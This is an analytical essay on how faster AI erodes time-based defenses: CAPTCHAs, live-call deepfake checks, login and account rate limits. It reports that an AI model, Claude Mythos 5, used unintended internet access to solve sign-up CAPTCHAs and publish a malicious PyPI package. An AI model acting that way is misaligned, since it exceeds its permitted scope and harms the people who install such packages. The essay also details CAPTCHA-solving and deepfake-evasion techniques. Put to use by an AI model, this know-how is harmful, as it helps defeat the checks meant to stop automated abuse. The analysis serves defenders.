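General-purpose agents also get past reCAPTCHA v2, Google's grid of street photographs. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. The United Nations University post *captchas losing ground to ai* describes a tool that sends the grid to a vision model and clicks on the squares the model identifies, in two to three seconds. The time limit on this kind of puzzle stopped being effective some time ago, and solving one costs a few cents at most.

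### Puzzles designed against agents

Liu and colleagues designed 27 new families of puzzles around tasks that browser-operating agents do badly, such as judging reflections and shadows, counting exactly, and dragging an object to the right place. Several families use motion to reveal a circle or a letter. The specks inside the shape move differently from those around it, so the shape can't be seen in any single screenshot. In other families, the solver has to work out which number ends up on top after a die rolls along a path, or put together a jigsaw whose pieces are moving pictures.

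Programs generate the puzzles and answers for 25 of the families, so a website can't run out of fresh puzzles. The researchers tested each candidate family by giving 20 puzzles to Gemini 3 Flash and ten to people. They kept a family only if the model passed less than 30% and people passed more than 90%. Gemini 3 Flash's low score in the final test is therefore partly a result of the selection. The other models' scores are better evidence because those models weren't used to select the families.

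People passed 98.8% of the puzzles. GPT-5.2 passed 5.9%, Gemini 3 Flash 3.2%, and Claude Opus 4.5 3.0%, while three other models passed around 1%. Wang and colleagues later borrowed two kinds of counting puzzle from the project and got similar results with seven different models, which failed all 140 attempts at counting holes and succeeded in six of 210 attempts at counting symbols.

The ranking of the models means little because the gaps are small. GPT-5.2 and Claude attempted only 135 puzzles each, and GPT-5.2 solved eight while Claude solved four. Claude solved two when the researchers ran it through the same software again for a different comparison.

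The agents failed mostly because they had trouble operating the page. In one jigsaw, the agent scrolled, never dragged a piece, and pressed Submit at the sixth step. On older puzzles, the agents' success rate rose slightly with the number of steps they took. On the new ones, success was almost unrelated to steps, time or reasoning, which further suggests that slowness was not what stopped them.

The 98.8% pass rate overstates how easy the puzzles are for people, because it comes from participants with a computing background and no time limit. Eight participants without that background passed 85.2% of their puzzles, and the oldest, who was over 80, passed 66.7%. One family of puzzles, which asks for all the views of the same wireframe object, took the computing group 121 seconds on average, so a two-minute limit would probably turn away about half of them. Some of the moving puzzles also require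 downloading about nine megabytes of pictures, which takes around 15 seconds at five megabits per second. A website that wanted a strict deadline would have to drop the slowest families.

### How much the delay is worth

Liu and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, six months before OpenAI previewed its Ultrafast mode. At 14 times the speed, the delay of 16 to 77 minutes per complex puzzle would shrink to between 69 seconds and 5.5 minutes.

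That is too simple, because the time spent on the page does not shrink. Liu and colleagues give only total times, so the share that went on the page has to be a guess. If it was one minute, the quickest attempt would take

(960 − 60) / 14 + 60 ≈ 124 seconds

and the slowest about 6.4 minutes. Against a two-minute limit, the margin at the quick end drops from 8 to just over 1. If the page took three minutes of the original 16, the attempt would still need almost four minutes, and no chip could bring it below three.

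The original times also include waiting unrelated to the puzzles. OpenAI's service was so slow at times that GPT-5.2 needed up to an hour for one step, and the researchers mention severe queuing. A customer with priority access would avoid much of that wait. The 77 minutes may reflect how busy the provider was more than the model's processing time, so a website shouldn't count it as protection.

So the delay gave about half a year of protection at the quick end of the range, and perhaps a year or two more at the slow end. Without it, accuracy still limits an attacker somewhat. At 5.9% accuracy, one attempt in 17 succeeds, so at 124 seconds per attempt, one agent working without a break would get through about every 35 minutes if the website let it keep trying.

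### What a solved puzzle costs

Each of GPT-5.2's successes cost about $390, and Liu and colleagues conclude that attacks would be "financially ruinous regardless of the compute budget". Their results for Gemini 3 Flash contradict this. It succeeded more than half as often as GPT-5.2, and its whole run cost $6.50. How much price deters attackers therefore depends on the cost of using Gemini 3 Flash.

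According to the paper's appendix, Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 519 puzzles in the main set. The cost averaged 1.25 cents per attempt, or about 39 cents per success at its 3.2% success rate.

The first figure may be wrong. If the model's 18,500 reasoning tokens are an average per puzzle, it used 9.6 million for the full set. At a total of $6.50, that would be 68 cents per million tokens, but *COGNITION* lists Google's price for the previous Flash model as $2.50 per million output tokens. If the $6.50 covered only the smaller set of 135 puzzles, the price would be about $2.60 per million, which is much closer to the listed price. An attempt would then have cost 4.8 cents and a success $1.50.

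Against a human solver who charges one cent, the margin is therefore either 39 or 150. The expiry formula gives

ln(39) / ln(10) ≈ 1.6 years

for the lower cost if prices fall tenfold a year, and

ln(150) / ln(5) ≈ 3.1 years

for the higher cost if they fall fivefold. Counting from early 2026, AI would become as cheap as people some time between autumn 2027 and spring 2029.

Human solvers might charge more for these puzzles because they take longer than most. A person takes 31 seconds on average, which costs 1.7 cents at a wage of $2 an hour. If solvers charged two cents, AI would match their price three to five months earlier. Until then, as with older CAPTCHAs, the price of human solvers limits what the puzzles can protect.

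All of this assumes that the success rate stays at 3.2%, but a new model could suddenly raise it. The table shows the effect of a higher success rate if prices stay the same.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Cost per success at 1.25 cents per attempt | Cost per success at 4.8 cents per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 39 cents | $1.50 |
| 10% | 13 cents | 48 cents |
| 50% | 2.5 cents | 9.6 cents |
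| 90% | 1.4 cents | 5.3 cents |

A model that solved these puzzles as reliably as the best models solved Bingo would cut the cost per success 28-fold. At the lower cost per attempt, this would immediately bring the cost per success within the range that human solvers charge. At the higher cost per attempt, model prices would have to keep falling for about another nine to twelve months to reach that range.

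One of the 27 families has already made such a jump. In Red Dot, the visitor has to click on dots soon after they appear. Gemini 3 Flash passed 15% of these puzzles at first. Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model read the puzzles' source code and write a hint for each family, and with the hint Gemini 3 Flash passed every Red Dot puzzle. The other families showed no net gain, so the overall pass rate only doubled, to 6.4%. But if a website lets visitors ask for a different puzzle, an attacker can keep asking until an easy one comes up. The puzzles then protect the website only as well as the weakest family does, so the website has to identify that family and withdraw it.

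The newest models may be better at interactive puzzles. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) mentions unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by Neal Agarwal that parodies CAPTCHAs. Some of his readers reported trouble with the fourth level or the twenty-first. The reports are weak evidence, and the game's puzzles differ from those of Liu and colleagues. If the reports are right, the dates above are too late, because those dates assume a model no more accurate than Gemini 3 Flash was at the start of the year.

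### Slow models that train fast ones

Once a model can solve a type of puzzle slowly, a much smaller program can learn to solve it fast. Salman and Bicakci showed this in September 2026 with the picture squares of reCAPTCHA v2. Their system combines a small image detector with an open-weight, seven-billion-parameter model that can reason about pictures. The detector classifies a square in 4 milliseconds, and the larger model takes 225. For a grid of nine squares, the detector needs about 0.04 seconds and the larger model about two seconds.

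The system uses the larger model only when the detector has low confidence, which happened for 30% of the squares. The detector and larger model together classified 85.4% of the test squares correctly, compared with 75.5% for the detector alone and 80.5% for the larger model alone.

The detector can also be trained on the larger model's answers. It could not recognize taxis at first, but after training on ten pictures labeled by the larger model, about as many as two puzzles contain, it recognized 96% of taxis. It reached 88% on tractors after 15 pictures. It reached only 48% on boats after the six available pictures, because rowing boats and yachts look so different. Each test used only five pictures of each kind, so these percentages are approximate.

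Salman and Bicakci then considered how a website might defend itself. Tiny changes to the pictures, computed to confuse that particular detector, cut its accuracy from 83% to zero. The larger model still got 75% right, and training the detector on that model's answers brought its accuracy back to 65%. In a simulated year with new changes to the pictures every month, the detector recovered each time. Training it on answers that were only about 70% correct worked as well as training it on perfect ones.

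The accuracy figures are for single squares. If mistakes were independent, a system with 85.4% accuracy would get all nine squares right only 24% of the time. But a real puzzle is easier than the test, because solving it means deciding whether each square contains a bus, for example, rather than which of 16 things it contains. For puzzles in which one object stretches across a grid of 16 squares, the larger model was too imprecise to be useful for training the detector.

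A website's margin can shrink suddenly. The expiry formula assumes a steady decline, but the time needed to identify a taxi fell more than fiftyfold after two puzzles. The detector also runs on the attacker's computer, with no fee per request. A forecast based on the price of large models applies only to the first few puzzles of a kind, because the attacker may not need a large model after that.

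A small program can learn from another model's answers only if those answers are right fairly often. A model that solves 3% of the puzzles by Liu and colleagues provides few correct answers, so for now their puzzles are safe from this method. But if some model reached 70% on one family of puzzles, a fast and nearly free solver for that family could follow within days. The endless supply of new puzzles, which stops a program from memorizing answers, would then be a drawback because it would also provide unlimited practice. It is an open question whether a small program could learn to drag jigsaw pieces as easily as it learns to recognize taxis.

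### A sign-up puzzle that ran out of time

In a real case from 2026, a deadline delayed an agent for a while. During a security exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had access to the open internet by mistake. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and it needed an account to do so.

The sign-up page had a CAPTCHA from hCaptcha and another from Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the model spent hundreds of the 1,022 pages of its reasoning transcript on them. It read Fastly's five distorted letters easily. Then hCaptcha asked for the odd one out among some animals, and the model deliberated at length over two nearly identical crocodiles. In an account that Schneier quotes, the model repeatedly went over the same pictures and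 doubted its conclusions, until it realized that the challenge had expired and it had to start again.

The model learned to solve the puzzles, InternetUA reports, but the website kept rejecting it because its reasoning took more than two minutes, and by then the security token had expired. During that period the deadline was the only obstacle, with a margin slightly above 1. The model eventually shortened its decision loop and got through. Anthropic confirms that the model registered the account with a disposable email address and published three versions of the package, which 15 systems installed.

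A modest gain in speed eliminates a margin that small. At the eightfold speed OpenAI now sells for GPT-6 Astra, two minutes of reasoning would take 15 seconds.

CAPTCHAs can discourage bulk abuse, because someone opening thousands of accounts to sell has to keep the cost of each one low. They offer little protection against an agent that needs only one account and has hours to get it. Mythos 5 needed a single account, and the runs in that series of incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so it could fail repeatedly and keep trying.

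### Watching how visitors behave

Large providers have been moving away from puzzles for years. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACAPTCHA*, describe how Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile replaced them with risk scores. The software monitors visitors' behavior for anything unusual, often without their noticing. Many websites have kept the older reCAPTCHA v2 because it is easy to install and gives a visible check.

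Behavior-based detection relies on programs acting differently from people, which has little to do with whether AI is slow. One common check is for traces left by browser-automation software. The solver by Salman and Bicakci leaves none, since it looks at the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard as a person would. Other signals are harder to avoid. An earlier solver by Plesner and colleagues did much worse without measures to hide its network address and imitate human mouse movements. But Wang and colleagues cite work in which programs learned humanlike patterns by trial and error and passed behavioral checks.

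Websites can use timing as one signal that a visitor is a bot. Wang and colleagues advise them to watch for a sudden rise in pass rates, or for solving times that become suspiciously alike. This catches careless attackers, but a fast program can avoid detection by pausing for varied lengths of time before it answers. Timing becomes less useful as AI gets faster, because fewer programs are too slow to pass as human.

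Google has also extended reCAPTCHA to recognize AI agents that identify themselves, and a draft standard called Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its requests. Both help a website treat honest agents differently from people, but they don't help with dishonest agents, which won't identify themselves.

### Using speed to prove that a visitor is an AI

Some website operators now want a test that keeps people out and lets AI agents in, the opposite of a CAPTCHA. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a person posing as an agent could mislead the others. Xu and colleagues designed aCAPTCHA for such sites. It sets a deadline that only AI can meet.

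The test has three rounds. In each, the visitor gets a dense technical text of about 500 words and a question with a short answer, and has 15 seconds to reply. Later texts refer back to earlier ones, so the visitor has to remember them. The texts scatter the relevant facts and include misleading early conclusions to defeat simple programs that search for keywords.

Xu and colleagues calculated how long a person would need at minimum. With a text of L tokens and an answer of A tokens, they add up reading at 5 tokens per second, 0.35 seconds to decide, and typing at 0.9 tokens per second:

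L / 5 + 0.35 + A / 0.9

For an average text of 682 tokens and a ten-token answer, this gives 148 seconds, nearly ten times the limit. For the shortest text, it gives 82 seconds. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, took a median of 7.1 seconds per round.

No people took the test, so the human figures come from a model in which a person reads every word. Someone who looked at the question first and skimmed for the answer might be quicker.

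The agent can have passed at most 13 of its 20 sessions, although Xu and colleagues report that it kept within the time limit in 18. Each session has up to three rounds and stops at the first wrong or late answer. The 20 sessions produced only 47 of a possible 60 rounds, so at least seven must have ended before the third round.

This is the only measure in this section that benefits from faster AI. People's reading speed is unlikely to change, so as models get faster, the operator can shorten the time limit without turning away genuine agents. The operator may have to shorten it, because a person could perhaps pass by using a fast AI service. If the service returns an answer in one second, the person has 14 seconds left to copy the text into a chat window and paste the answer back, which is tight but perhaps possible, although Xu and colleagues argue that a person who handled any step would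 be too slow. Even when an agent passes, the operator doesn't learn who controls it or what they want.

A website can't use the same timing to keep AI out, because a program that can answer in seven seconds can also wait three minutes.

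## Checking that a voice or face on a live call is real

An attacker has much less time to respond on a live call than on a sign-up page. In conversation, people tend to answer about 200 milliseconds after the other person stops talking, so a one-second pause is easy to notice. Someone who phones an accounts department in the voice of the company's chief executive has to keep up that pace. For years, software that imitates voices was too slow, which gave listeners some unplanned protection.

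A real-time deepfake is a copied voice or face that software produces during a call. How much protection a live call still gives depends on how the impostor makes the voice. Notebookcheck's *The cloned voice on the phone* (2026) distinguishes two methods. With text-to-speech, somebody types words and the software speaks them. With voice conversion, the impostor talks normally and the software changes only the sound of the voice, so a person still chooses the words and reacts to questions.

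### How long it takes to change a voice

A voice converter adds delay because it has to collect a short piece of speech and then process it. *MeanVC* (2025) describes a converter that collects 160 milliseconds of speech at a time and takes about 52 milliseconds to convert it on a single core of a server processor, for a total delay of about 212 milliseconds. A faster processor can't shorten the time spent collecting speech, which is about three quarters of the total.

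But designers can shorten the delay. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports a total delay of 77 milliseconds. *Zero-VC* (2026) describes a converter that doesn't wait for later sounds before converting earlier ones, and that processes a second of speech in 63 milliseconds on a server processor. Desktop computers are fast enough too. Notebookcheck cites measurements by the company Koe AI on a desktop processor without a graphics card, which range from 20 milliseconds for the converter LLVC to 190 for RVC.

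*Deepfake CAPTCHA* (Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues, 2023) sets the limit at one second from microphone to loudspeaker, because a longer delay might make the victim suspicious. Even the 212-millisecond converter needs only about a fifth of that time, so the limit no longer stops it. The limit probably stopped working in the early 2020s, since Yasur and colleagues found 25 papers from the previous three years on converters that could process speech as it arrived.

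*X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says that it is still difficult to copy a voice faithfully with only a short delay, but an attacker may not need the most faithful copy. *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing*, by Alobera, López and Lasa, describes live cloning at NCC Group, a security firm that tests its clients' defenses, and says that five minutes of recorded speech can be enough. The team used a laptop with a modest graphics processor, according to Enterprise Security Tech. TechNewsWorld reports that they described their equipment and recordings as "good enough" rather than exceptional.

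### A delay budget for a conversation

The pause that a listener hears includes more than the conversion:

pause = line to the caller + time to start a reply + time to make the voice + line back

Notebookcheck puts the delay of an ordinary mobile connection at 100 to 200 milliseconds. The table assumes 150 milliseconds each way. It compares an honest caller, an impostor who speaks through a converter, and a fully automated caller whose software also has to compose the words.

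| Step, in milliseconds | Honest caller | Person with a converter | Automated caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line to the caller | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Noticing that the listener has finished | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Composing the start of a reply | 200 | 200 | 467 |
| Making the voice | 0 | 77 to 212 | 200 |
| Line back to the listener | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| **Pause the listener hears** | **500** | **577 to 712** | **1,267** |

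The second row is zero for people because they usually anticipate the end of a sentence and prepare their answer before it comes. The three figures for the automated caller's own work are assumptions. The software waits for 300 milliseconds of silence, then the language model takes another 300 milliseconds to begin and 167 milliseconds to produce ten tokens at 60 tokens per second. The speech generator then needs 200 milliseconds to produce its first sound.

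With these delays, a converter is hard to notice. An honest caller would pause for 400 milliseconds on a good line and 600 on a poor one. An impostor on a good line would pause for 477 to 612 milliseconds, almost entirely within that range.

The automated caller responds about three quarters of a second late, and faster chips would help only a little. At 750 tokens per second, the ten tokens would take 13 milliseconds instead of 167, and the pause would still be about 1.1 seconds. Models that take in and produce sound without converting it to text in between save more time. OpenAI said in May 2024 that GPT-4o answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average. If an attacker passed GPT-4o's voice through one of the converters above, the listener would hear a pause of roughly 700 to 830 milliseconds. Software can also cover a pause by starting with "well" or a sigh while it generates the rest.

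### Official advice about lag

Some official advice still treats delay as a warning sign. The *Deep Fakes* page of BSI, the German cybersecurity agency, lists "high delay" among the typical flaws of synthetic voices. The page explains that most methods need to process some of the speech before they can copy it well. That is still true, but MeanVC waits for only 160 milliseconds of speech, which is now too short to stand out. The page is also out of date, since it calls the EU's AI Act a draft and the act became law in August 2024.

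The FBI's December 2025 warning, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, tells people to watch for "voice call lag time". The FBI had given similar advice a year earlier. But the newer warning also says that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify and recommends checks that don't depend on the sound of the call.

A long lag is still a reason for caution, because a badly configured fake may have one, but it is weak evidence because poor connections also cause lag. Advice to be wary of lag becomes harmful if it leads people to trust a caller who answers promptly.

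### Asking for something unexpected

The person receiving a call can try to cause a flaw in a deepfake rather than wait for one to appear. An early version of this approach, rtCAPTCHA, required callers to read distorted text aloud and checked their face and voice against a database. It relied on attackers being unable to produce the right face and voice quickly enough. Yasur and colleagues point out that this protection stopped working once real-time deepfakes arrived, because an impostor can read the text through a voice converter.

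*DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed making the task itself difficult for the software, and Yasur and colleagues developed the idea for phone calls. Their system, D-CAPTCHA, asks the caller to hum a tune, say, or to speak while clapping. A voice converter trained on calm speech tends to distort other sounds. The response has to meet four conditions:

- **Realism.** It has to sound like a genuine recording.
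- **Identity.** The voice has to match the one that gave the caller's name just before, so that the impostor can't switch the converter off during the task.
- **Task.** The caller has to do what the system asked.
- **Time.** The first sound has to arrive within about one second of a tone that follows the instructions.

The system randomly picks a type of task and then its details, such as which song to hum. Yasur and colleagues list 28 types, many of which have a known workaround. A clap sounds the same whoever does it, so an impostor can turn off the voice converter and clap. If asked to talk and clap together, the impostor can convert the speech and add the clap from a second microphone. Humming, singing and laughing are harder to fake because the voice is part of the sound.

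To test the system, the researchers recorded 20 volunteers doing nine kinds of task, which gave 3,317 genuine responses. They made the fakes by running recordings like these through StarGANv2-VC, a voice converter from 2021. In an earlier test, 41 people who were expecting fakes had rated clips, and StarGANv2-VC did best, fooling them 46% of the time by the researchers' measure. Three programs then checked each response for realism, identity and task, with each program set to reject 1% of genuine responses.

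Depending on the task, the three programs together caught 89% to 100% of the fakes and rejected at most 2.3% of the genuine responses. Overall accuracy was 91% to 100%. The best detector that analyzed only ordinary speech caught 66% of fakes, with an accuracy of 71%.

Much of the improvement probably came from the identity and task checks. SpecRNet, the detector that did best on ordinary speech, got worse on every kind of challenge and did little better than guessing when the caller talked and clapped. Other detectors improved on some tasks, mostly by modest amounts.

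Yasur and colleagues didn't test the one-second time limit, so their detection rates don't measure the effect of speed. The limit is meant to stop impostors from using slower, better software that converts a complete recording. If the caller has to hum for five seconds, that software can't start until the humming ends, however fast the chip is, so the limit should keep working against that method.

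But a model could also generate the humming directly from the instruction, without converting anyone's performance. If it responded as quickly as GPT-4o did to speech in 2024, it would meet the time limit. It is still unclear whether it could hum convincingly in a particular person's voice. The 2023 detection rates don't show this, because they measure how one converter from 2021 performed on sounds it wasn't trained on.

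### Moving faces

GOTCHA, by Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2024), extended the idea with eight challenges for video calls, and *PITCH* (2024) used challenges on audio calls to help software tag suspicious callers. Video gives the checker more evidence, because a swapped face can visibly flicker at its edges or break up behind a hand. PITCH's approach needs no video, so it also works on ordinary phone calls.

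*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports that GOTCHA tested recordings of 47 people with face-swapping software from around 2022. Firc and colleagues tried newer software in 108 live sessions. Six volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and used the free programs DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion to appear with someone else's face in the other 72. All the sessions ran on one computer with an RTX 5080, a consumer graphics card. FaceFusion needed four photographs of each person it imitated.

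Each session began with two seconds of sitting still, then a random series of head turns, expressions and hand movements. The researchers scored the detector by AUC, the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine session, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AUC rose from 0.878 while people sat still to 0.988 while they moved. The complete system let through two of the 72 attacks, but it also rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions, a rate at which a bank would refuse many real customers.

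Covering part of the face, which GOTCHA had found effective, made FaceFusion harder to detect than sitting still did. The detection AUC fell from 0.910 to 0.840. The researchers had switched on the program's optional mask, which leaves hands and other objects in front of the face unaltered. They didn't repeat the test without it, so the cause isn't certain. If the mask did cause the drop, attackers can sometimes defeat a whole category of challenges by changing one setting. That would weaken *DF-Captcha*'s argument that defenders have the advantage because challenges are easier to invent than deepfake technology.

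Firc and colleagues also measured how long people took to perform a requested action and have the system accept it. The median was 3.1 seconds for honest people, 3.6 for those using FaceFusion and 4.0 for those using DeepFaceLive. The extra time includes generating the face and sending it through a virtual camera, a program that passes the fake video to the call as if it came from a webcam.

A deadline based on these times would work badly. A limit of 3.6 seconds would still let through half of the FaceFusion responses. A randomly chosen attack response took longer than an honest one only about 65% of the time, and averaging over a whole session raised that to 73%. The true difference may be larger, because the researchers left out sessions that timed out. But attackers shorten the delay whenever they buy a faster graphics card or improve the software, while honest people will still need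 about 3.1 seconds.

Visual flaws are therefore most of what still exposes a live face swap. A faster chip can reduce them indirectly by running a larger model in the same time, but nobody can predict from chip speeds when a swapped face will still look real during a quick turn of the head.

### Listening more carefully

The average listener can still often recognize a fake voice, so Lyu's (2025) claim in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* that voice cloning has crossed the "indistinguishable threshold" is slightly too strong. Notebookcheck describes a May 2026 study by Müller and Choong of Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security, in which 1,768 people judged recordings from 138 speech systems. They recognized 71.2% of the fakes, compared with 72.9% in a similar 2021 study, but only 61% to 66% of those from commercial services and systems based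 on language models.

Listeners' accuracy on genuine recordings changed more, falling from 72.7% in 2021 to 64.1%. If a bank clerk with this level of skill took 1,000 calls, one of them fake, the clerk would suspect about 359 honest customers and still have more than a one in four chance of missing the fake. Training people to be more suspicious would probably help them catch more fakes, but also lead them to doubt more honest callers.

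A program did much better, with an accuracy above 94.5% in all conditions. If it wrongly flagged 5.5% of honest calls, it would still raise 55 false alarms in the same 1,000 calls. It may also be less accurate on real calls than on prepared recordings. Yasur and colleagues note that compression on a phone line can remove the traces that detectors look for, and Firc and colleagues note that detectors often do poorly on new kinds of fake.

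### A $129 million fraud

In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three men over one of the largest known AI impersonation frauds. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the loss at $129 million ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), the men and their partners allegedly imitated the voices or images of company executives and of lawyers at major firms between 2024 and 2026, and persuaded employees to wire them money.

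*A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) reports losses including about $11.5 million from a British technology company and nearly $5 million from a Missouri hospital system. No court has convicted any of the three defendants on these charges, and lawyers for one deny them. The official announcement doesn't name the software, so we can't tell from this case how quickly the fakes responded.

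The fraud relied on more than a convincing voice. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, by Brinsa, describes how a group approached an employee of a New York investment bank in October 2024. An email that seemed to come from the chief executive mentioned a confidential deal and came with a nondisclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call. If the employee asked whether any colleague had signed the agreement, the fake lawyer was scripted to say that nobody else had yet, which gave the employee a reason not to check with anyone. Prosecutors say the group was after about $2.85 million. The employee authorized a transfer, but the bank's back office stopped it.

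### Calling back and agreed passwords

If the employee had hung up and called the chief executive's usual number, the phone network would have connected them to the real executive instead of the impostor. Faster or cheaper AI doesn't change where that call goes, although cheaper AI may increase the number of calls that people have to check.

The callback number has to come from a source the caller doesn't control. The FBI advises finding it independently. Notebookcheck passes on similar advice from the German police and warns against using the redial key, because fraudsters can make a false number appear on the display. In the New York case, calling the number in the email would have reached the fake lawyer.

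Calling back fails if criminals have taken over the real person's phone number, or if the victim agrees not to call. It also delays honest requests by a few minutes, or longer if the executive is on a plane. Fraudsters often exploit this delay by inventing an emergency. A company can reduce the pressure on its staff by making the call compulsory for every new bank account or large transfer, so no employee has to decide whether to doubt the boss.

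An agreed password works because the impostor doesn't know it. If the word is one of 10,000 equally likely words and the listener allows one guess, the impostor has a one in 10,000 chance of getting it right, no matter how fast the AI is.

A family password can leak, though. An impostor could phone the daughter in her father's voice, ask her for the password, and then use it on the father. Both should therefore refuse to say it on a call they didn't make. People may also forget a password when they are frightened. Notebookcheck suggests asking about something only the real person would know, such as a dog's nickname from 1998. This works as long as nobody has posted the answer online. Fraudsters tend to respond to such questions by crying, hurrying the victim or handing the phone to a supposed lawyer, so it is safer to hang up and ask the question on the return call.

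## Rate limits on logins, accounts and web pages

A login page can limit guessing by refusing further attempts after a fixed number of wrong answers, so a faster attacker gets no extra guesses. Other limits on automated visitors are weaker, though people often call them rate limits too. A cap on what each account or network address may do in an hour works only if new accounts and addresses are expensive enough. A computing toll makes each visitor's machine do some work before it gets a page, which deters a crawler only if the work costs more than the page is worth.

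### Counting failed logins

The US government's login standard, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the standards agency NIST, allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account with any one authenticator, such as a password or a code generator. The service must then disable that authenticator until the owner registers it again. The rule appears under "Rate Limiting (Throttling)", although the cap is the same however quickly the attempts are made.

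NIST chose the number with six-digit codes in mind. There are a million of them, so the chance that 100 guesses include the right one is

100 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 10,000

whether the guesses take a second or a year. A program that becomes a thousand times faster uses up its 100 guesses sooner and then has none left. This safeguard therefore has no expiry date.

The limit is slightly weaker than the calculation suggests, because NIST recommends resetting the count of failed attempts whenever the owner logs in. If the owner logs in daily, an attacker could make 99 guesses a day, or about 36,000 a year, and would have about a 3.5% chance of guessing a six-digit code in that time.

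An hourly cap is much weaker. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, part of an older standard from a nonprofit that works on web security, allows 100 failed attempts per hour on an account. That comes to 876,000 a year. If the code changes after every guess, the chance of at least one hit in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^876,000 ≈ 58%

Speed doesn't help the attacker here either, but waiting does, and a program can wait at almost no cost.

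A strict limit on failed logins also lets anyone lock the owner out by failing 100 times on purpose. To make this less likely, NIST suggests a bot check before each login, or waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour as failures add up. The server times the waits, so a faster model can't shorten them.

AI could still improve the guesses. This wouldn't help against random codes, but people choose their own passwords, often badly. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* tells services to reject common passwords, using a list long enough that an attacker will probably reach the cap on guesses before trying a password that isn't on it. This assumes that attackers guess popular passwords. A model that had read someone's public posts might make better guesses about that person's password, and a general list wouldn't cover them.

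Counting failed guesses also protects an account only while the attacker has to submit them to the server. Thieves who copy the password database can test guesses on their own machines, with no limit on attempts. NIST therefore requires services to store passwords in a form that makes each guess take a lot of computation to test, and recommends increasing the amount as computers get faster.

### What an account has to cost

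Suppose that a service allows each account 100 requests an hour. The total that one customer can make is then

requests per hour = 100 × number of accounts

One account can make 2,400 requests a day, and 1,250 accounts can make three million. The server enforces the cap perfectly in both cases.

Whether the cap holds depends on what an account costs and how long it lasts. If the service closes an abusive account after L hours, and each request is worth v to the attacker after paying for it, the cap deters the attacker only when

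cost of an account > 100 × L × v

For example, an account capped at 100 requests an hour can make 24,000 requests in ten days. If each request is worth a tenth of a cent, the account is worth $24. If the account costs 26 cents to open, the margin (cost divided by value) is 0.26 / 24, or about 0.01. To raise the margin to 1, the service could increase the cost of an account to $24, close abusive accounts within 2.6 hours, or cut the cap to about one request an hour.

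The 26 cents in the example above is the average price of a US phone verification in the year to July 2025. Many platforms ask new users to enter a code from a text message, and sellers provide these verifications using throwaway phone numbers. University of Cambridge researchers publish a daily index of the prices. Over the same period, a verification averaged 10 cents for the UK and 8 cents for Russia. It cost $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the paper behind the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. Its co-author Jon Roozenbeek told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial". Even the Japanese price would leave the margin in the example at about 0.2.

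Cheaper AI weakens these rate limits only indirectly. It reduces the cost of getting through a sign-up page, including any CAPTCHA, but the price of a phone number depends on SIM cards and identity rules.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The best evidence on limits per account comes from efforts to copy AI models by querying them in bulk. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which companies often do with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It counted over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

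Anthropic later reported larger figures. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter of June 10 in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million and gave figures for other companies. The table shows how heavily each account was used.

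| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | 36 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 days | 1 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 12 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | 0.6 |
| Moonshot | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 0.2 |

All of these averages are far below 100 an hour. They are calculated as if every account was active around the clock for the whole period, so accounts that Anthropic closed early must have worked faster. But the gap is wide enough that a cap of 100 an hour would probably have stopped very little.

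Lowering the cap to ten requests an hour per account would have raised the number of accounts Alibaba needed on its busiest day from 3,500 to 12,500. Text-message verifications for the extra 9,000 would have cost only about $2,300 at the US price, though each account also needs an email address and a means of payment. The same cap would block an honest programmer whose coding agent makes dozens of requests for a single task.

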